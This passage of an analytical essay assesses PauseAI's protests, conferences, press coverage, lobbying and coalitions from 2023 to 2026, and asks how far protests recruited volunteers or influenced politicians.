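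People who joined because of a protest are much harder to find. The best example is Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK. He told Foot that Alistair Stewart had organised the first London protest, in 2023, and that he himself "showed up", making two protesters. The protest may have drawn Miller in, but anyone willing to join a protest that small was probably convinced already.

In comments under da Rui and Fournes's appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, other volunteers described how they had joined. A maths teacher who became a founding director of PauseAI Australia had read posts online and discussed the risks privately. A software developer had listened to podcasts and then, in January 2026, found a recording of Connor Leahy's talk at the first PauseCon. He joined the Discord server, went to the second PauseCon and quit his job to volunteer full time.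 Fournes spent about six months in 2023 working out where he could be most useful. None of them mentioned a protest. They are a small and unrepresentative group, though, because people who comment on a long forum article are likely to have found PauseAI by reading, while someone who joined after taking a flyer in the street might never write there.

Miller does not expect protests to be the main source of growth either. He thinks growth will come mainly from progress in AI, because PauseAI's name is well known and easy to find online when people start to worry. The surge in sign-ups in September 2026 fits his view. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days of that month's alarming news about AI, and the surge began before the protest at Downing Street.

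Signing up also doesn't make someone an active volunteer. Earlier in 2026, Miller told a reader that PauseAI UK had about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. He hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, but with the money and staff he had then, he saw about a 20% chance of getting them before AI transforms the world.

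Da Rui and Fournes cite research that also suggests protests play a modest role in recruitment. People mostly join movements through someone they already trust. In a 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in the American South, the sociologist Doug McAdam compared applicants who took part with those who withdrew. The two groups differed mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, and less in how strongly they believed in the cause. Protests may therefore be better for recruiting participants' friends than for winning over strangers.

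PauseAI could not have told from its own records whether the protests brought people in. In 2026 it began using Activoice, a tool that lets people send personalised emails to their representatives. Da Rui and Fournes say that the first campaign with it produced PauseAI's "first actual participation numbers", and that PauseAI had no way of tracking them before, which includes the whole period from 2023 to 2025. Organisers who say that the protests brought people in may be right, but they are relying on memory. PauseAI now gets 200 applications a month, and could learn a good deal by asking each applicant what prompted them to apply.

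### Training and commitment

There is better evidence that bringing volunteers together makes them more active. Da Rui and Fournes write that some people at the first PauseCon had already organised a protest or met politicians, while others still felt awkward talking to their families about AI.

Miller says the conference gave the German chapter the "renewed purpose" behind its professors' petition, which asked the German government to support red lines for AI, or limits that no developer may cross. A Die Zeit newsletter and several national radio programmes mentioned the petition.

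Da Rui and Fournes don't mention the conference in their account. They say the German chapter issued the statement "autonomously", and a co-leader of that chapter contributed to their article. They attribute the growth of its local groups to a full-time volunteer who travels to new cities, helps people there plan their first event and stays in touch through monthly calls. The conference may have encouraged the German chapter, but the chapter evidently had its own method of building local groups.

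Neither account credits the protest. The second PauseCon, which drew about 80 people from fifteen countries to Brussels in February 2026, suggests that a conference can produce such results without one. Within weeks, according to da Rui and Fournes, some attendees had founded a Belgian chapter, launched the largest AI safety events of the year in Czechia and started a group of volunteer lawyers. PauseAI had planned a large demonstration in Brussels too, but neither Miller nor da Rui and Fournes mention one among the results. If it did not take place, the Brussels conference led to at least as many new projects as the London conference did, without a protest. The comparison is rough, since the Brussels conference was bigger and PauseAI had more experience by then.

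The protest may still have strengthened people's commitment in ways that nobody recorded. One participant in a similar conference, which PauseAI US held in Washington in 2026, had never been to a protest before. This person thought the protest outside the Capitol drew little outside attention but helped the group feel like people who stand up together, and left keener to attend another. The participant already worked on AI risk, so this is evidence about commitment, not recruitment. It is also a single account from a separate organisation, but even a very small protest could have this benefit.

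### Press coverage

PauseAI's claim to have attracted media attention is easier to check. An early version of its press list, from around February 2024, has 13 entries. PauseAI describes six as being about its protests: Wired, Politico, Euronews, Bloomberg, ReadWrite and VentureBeat. The Verge and Fortune are presumably listed for their reports on the protest at University College London. PauseAI wrote the TIME article itself, two entries are podcast interviews with Joep Meindertsma, and one is an article about the danger of relying on safety tests. The last, from CryptoRank, has no description.

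Six to eight articles in nine months is still a lot for a group that brought out a few dozen people at most. A researcher who studied the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops argued in 2023 that such coverage was to be expected. Small groups had won publicity for that campaign by occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes and by protesting naked at a World Food Summit. The researcher found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people, yet Europe stopped approving new GM crops for several years from 1999. The researcher's AI example was the protest at University College London, where a handful of people got coverage in several news outlets because Sam Altman was on a world tour and reporters already wanted to write about AI.

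The researcher acknowledged having taken part in several AI protests and being less sure of the lessons for AI than of the history. The argument that protests get coverage out of proportion to their size is right about the best-known protests of 2023. But the protests in New York and The Hague that summer are not known to have attracted any coverage, and a study that begins with a protest in the news will find that protests get into the news. A tiny protest can also get coverage "out of proportion" to its size from a single article, because one article about five people is a lot of coverage per person.

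Factors besides publicity also helped defeat GM crops. Opposition in Britain rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999 as coverage grew more hostile, but those were also the years of mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep. Campaigners had allies in the Green parties that sat in several governments, and individual countries could impose their own bans. The researcher considered the lack of such allies the main obstacle for AI protesters and expected a pause to be hard to achieve in the short run.

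Most reporters conveyed that the protesters wanted a pause, at least partly because the word is in the group's name. Organisers can apparently get one idea into a headline, but they cannot reliably choose which one. Headlines seldom mentioned the treaty that PauseAI considers essential. Of the group's narrower complaints, they mentioned OpenAI's military work but not Google's broken promises.

Da Rui and Fournes say that the BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the London march of February 2026, and that The Wall Street Journal, The Independent, The Guardian and others used images of its placards to illustrate articles about public concern over AI. Miller had listed the Journal and The Independent among the outlets that covered the march, so a reader who follows up his list may find less about it than expected.

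Da Rui and Fournes think each photograph helps make a pause seem the natural thing for worried people to ask for. Nobody has tested whether readers notice the placards, but the idea is plausible. It may be the best reason to hold a protest that gets little press on the day, because newspapers can keep using a good photograph for months. The photographs help PauseAI's message more than they inform readers, who could easily conclude that most people worried about AI want a pause.

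### Invisible lobbying

Meindertsma has made the most modest claim for the protests. In an online discussion, someone suggested that PauseAI concentrated on protests and the press, and that another group should get citizens to talk to politicians. Meindertsma replied that the protests were "a small portion of what we do" and that PauseAI had got most of its results "through invisible volunteer lobbying". He said he had spent far more of his time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than on protests. He had built a tool to help volunteers write to their representatives, and had run workshops on how to do it.

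He didn't name the results, and in that discussion he had a reason to stress the lobbying. Other evidence mostly supports him. MPs whom volunteers had emailed signed the 2025 letter to Google DeepMind. Miller believes that three MPs, Iqbal Mohamed, Ben Lake and Shockat Adam, used PauseAI's notes in their speeches in the debate that December. Mohamed has since proposed one of PauseAI's amendments to a cyber security bill. Miller also admitted, when a reader pressed him, that the documentary screening in Parliament had attracted only two MPs, one peer and four or five members of staff. That attendance was disappointing, but there is no similar record of politicians reached by a protest.

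Some claims about lobbying are weak too. In its September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI reported that its volunteers "and others" had contacted US senators about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, a margin so wide that the result can hardly have depended on any one group's lobbying.

Meindertsma argued that protesting and lobbying make each other easier. Protests get people's attention, and lobbyists then give politicians the background. Protests also bring in volunteers, who can become lobbyists, and make the group's name familiar, so that a politician knows a visiting lobbyist represents more than one person. He pointed out that Greenpeace had worked this way for decades.

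This theory is sensible, but PauseAI's history offers little evidence for it. Hardly anyone is on record as having joined through a protest, and no politician is known to have agreed to a meeting because of one. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, written by Australian volunteers, describes seeking meetings by email and letter instead. One volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and got a meeting, where a staff member said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. PauseAI had been protesting in Melbourne since 2023, though this politician may have represented an area far from Melbourne. A volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after a single letter.

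The leaders who took over in December 2025 see protests mainly as a way to show politicians how many voters care about the issue. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI and believes it, but does nothing because none of her voters have written to her about it. They say they met a real example at their Brussels conference, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

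Bricmont's request is good evidence that some politicians want to see a crowd before they act, but it doesn't show that a small one would impress them. Da Rui and Fournes compare an unpopular opinion to an empty restaurant, which nobody wants to choose for a date even if the food is wonderful. They say that a visible movement fills the restaurant, but a protest of 20 people looks a lot like the empty one.

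Meindertsma's theory could work with a small protest, because a few people can make a name familiar or meet a new volunteer. The newer theory needs a large protest, preferably a local one. Many of the roughly 60 people outside DeepMind in June 2025 had probably come for the conference, some from abroad, so an MP had no reason to count them as voters. Emails from constituents are better evidence that voters care. PauseAI's first coordinated email campaign, in early 2026, produced thousands of messages to representatives in fourteen countries, far more than the attendance at any of its protests. But spending an afternoon at a protest shows more commitment than sending an email in under a minute, which is a reason to combine the two if enough people come.

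Ministers may also listen more to the AI industry's own experts than to protesters. On the day of the Downing Street protest in September 2026, Louise Haigh, the deputy to the prime minister, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those "at the forefront" of developing AI, Foot reported. PauseAI had been repeating those experts' warnings for three years.

### Objections from people who share the concern

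Some people who worry about AI have also criticised small protests. In one discussion, a critic said that a protest drawn only from the effective altruism community would be "pathetically small", and that it might get a few curious articles but was unlikely to scare or influence anybody. Another participant answered that each extra person adds about the same amount to a protest's impact, so joining a small one is as worthwhile as joining a large one.

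The critic's prediction fits PauseAI's protests up to February 2025 fairly well. The protests got some curious articles, and no company or government is known to have changed anything because of them. The reply fits less well, because PauseAI's larger protests did not reliably get more coverage than its smaller ones.

The critic proposed forming coalitions, especially with people who campaign on AI's present harms. PauseAI UK did this for the march of February 2026. Miller told Transformer that the much smaller protest at DeepMind the previous summer "was leading to this". He may have meant that it gave the organisers practice and contacts. But much of the increase in turnout came from the coalition, because Pull the Plug, which brought perhaps half of the marchers, did not exist at the time of the DeepMind protest.

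Coalitions can also make the message less clear. One marcher, who approved of working with other groups, complained in a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning extinction. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk that day. Both accounts may be right, since several of them spoke. PauseAI would have this problem even without allies. A director of the Australian chapter estimated that about half of the people who join it are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The chapter responds by bringing every conversation with a politician or journalist back to extinction, which is easier to do in a meeting than on a march.

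#### Do large movements start small?

Another critic feared that small protests would do harm because many people would first hear about the danger from what looked like a fringe group. An organiser of the San Francisco protests called this fear baseless but admitted there was no good data on either side. A volunteer who welcomes new members suggested testing it by handing out flyers and tallying people's responses. The volunteer expected a quarter to a half of passers-by to be open to the idea of extinction, and most of the others to be more interested in jobs, deepfakes or weapons. This test would measure how people respond to a conversation, which is not quite the same as how they respond to a protest.

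A milder version of this worry is that people who want a pause do not want to be associated with PauseAI. A French supporter pointed out that the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. PauseAI's statement had just over 700 signatures in September 2025. Fournes replied that signatures are the visible top layer of a movement and that PauseAI is building the layers underneath. The institute also has much more money and better-known supporters, so the gap is weak evidence of whether protests put people off.

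The San Francisco organiser went further, claiming that small protests are "the only way to get to big protests". A third critic disagreed, citing campaigns he had been involved in against an American internet copyright bill and a new railway station in his German home town. He remembered both producing big protests almost at once, after a burst of news and online discussion, without months of small ones first. He thought that if a protest movement doesn't grow much for many months, it probably never will.

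Someone else replied that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest before anyone planned the station. This person added that Germans protested in huge numbers after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 because an anti-nuclear movement already existed to organise them, while the same news led to almost no protest in other countries. On this view, a small movement is worth having because it can act quickly when something happens.

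The organiser of PauseAI's San Francisco protests said attendance held steady at 25 to 40, which is too high for at least one protest if KQED was right that a dozen people were there in May 2024. That looks like the stagnation the critic described. Attendance in London was also flat until February 2025, but then it grew, so his prediction was wrong there.

The largest London crowd came in November 2026. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, published the next day in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reported that nearly 1,000 people had marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a pause. The date and size match those of the rally that Mills attributed to PauseAI without naming the city, which places that rally in London. It is still unclear who counted the marchers.

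That march took place two months after the alarming news of September, as the critic would expect. But PauseAI was also there to mobilise people, which fits the Fukushima example, and it had three years of practice in London. Separating the effect of the news from that of PauseAI's organising would require comparing London with a city that heard the same news but had little history of protest about AI. Berlin, where PauseAI held a rally that September, might serve, but no count of the crowd there is known.
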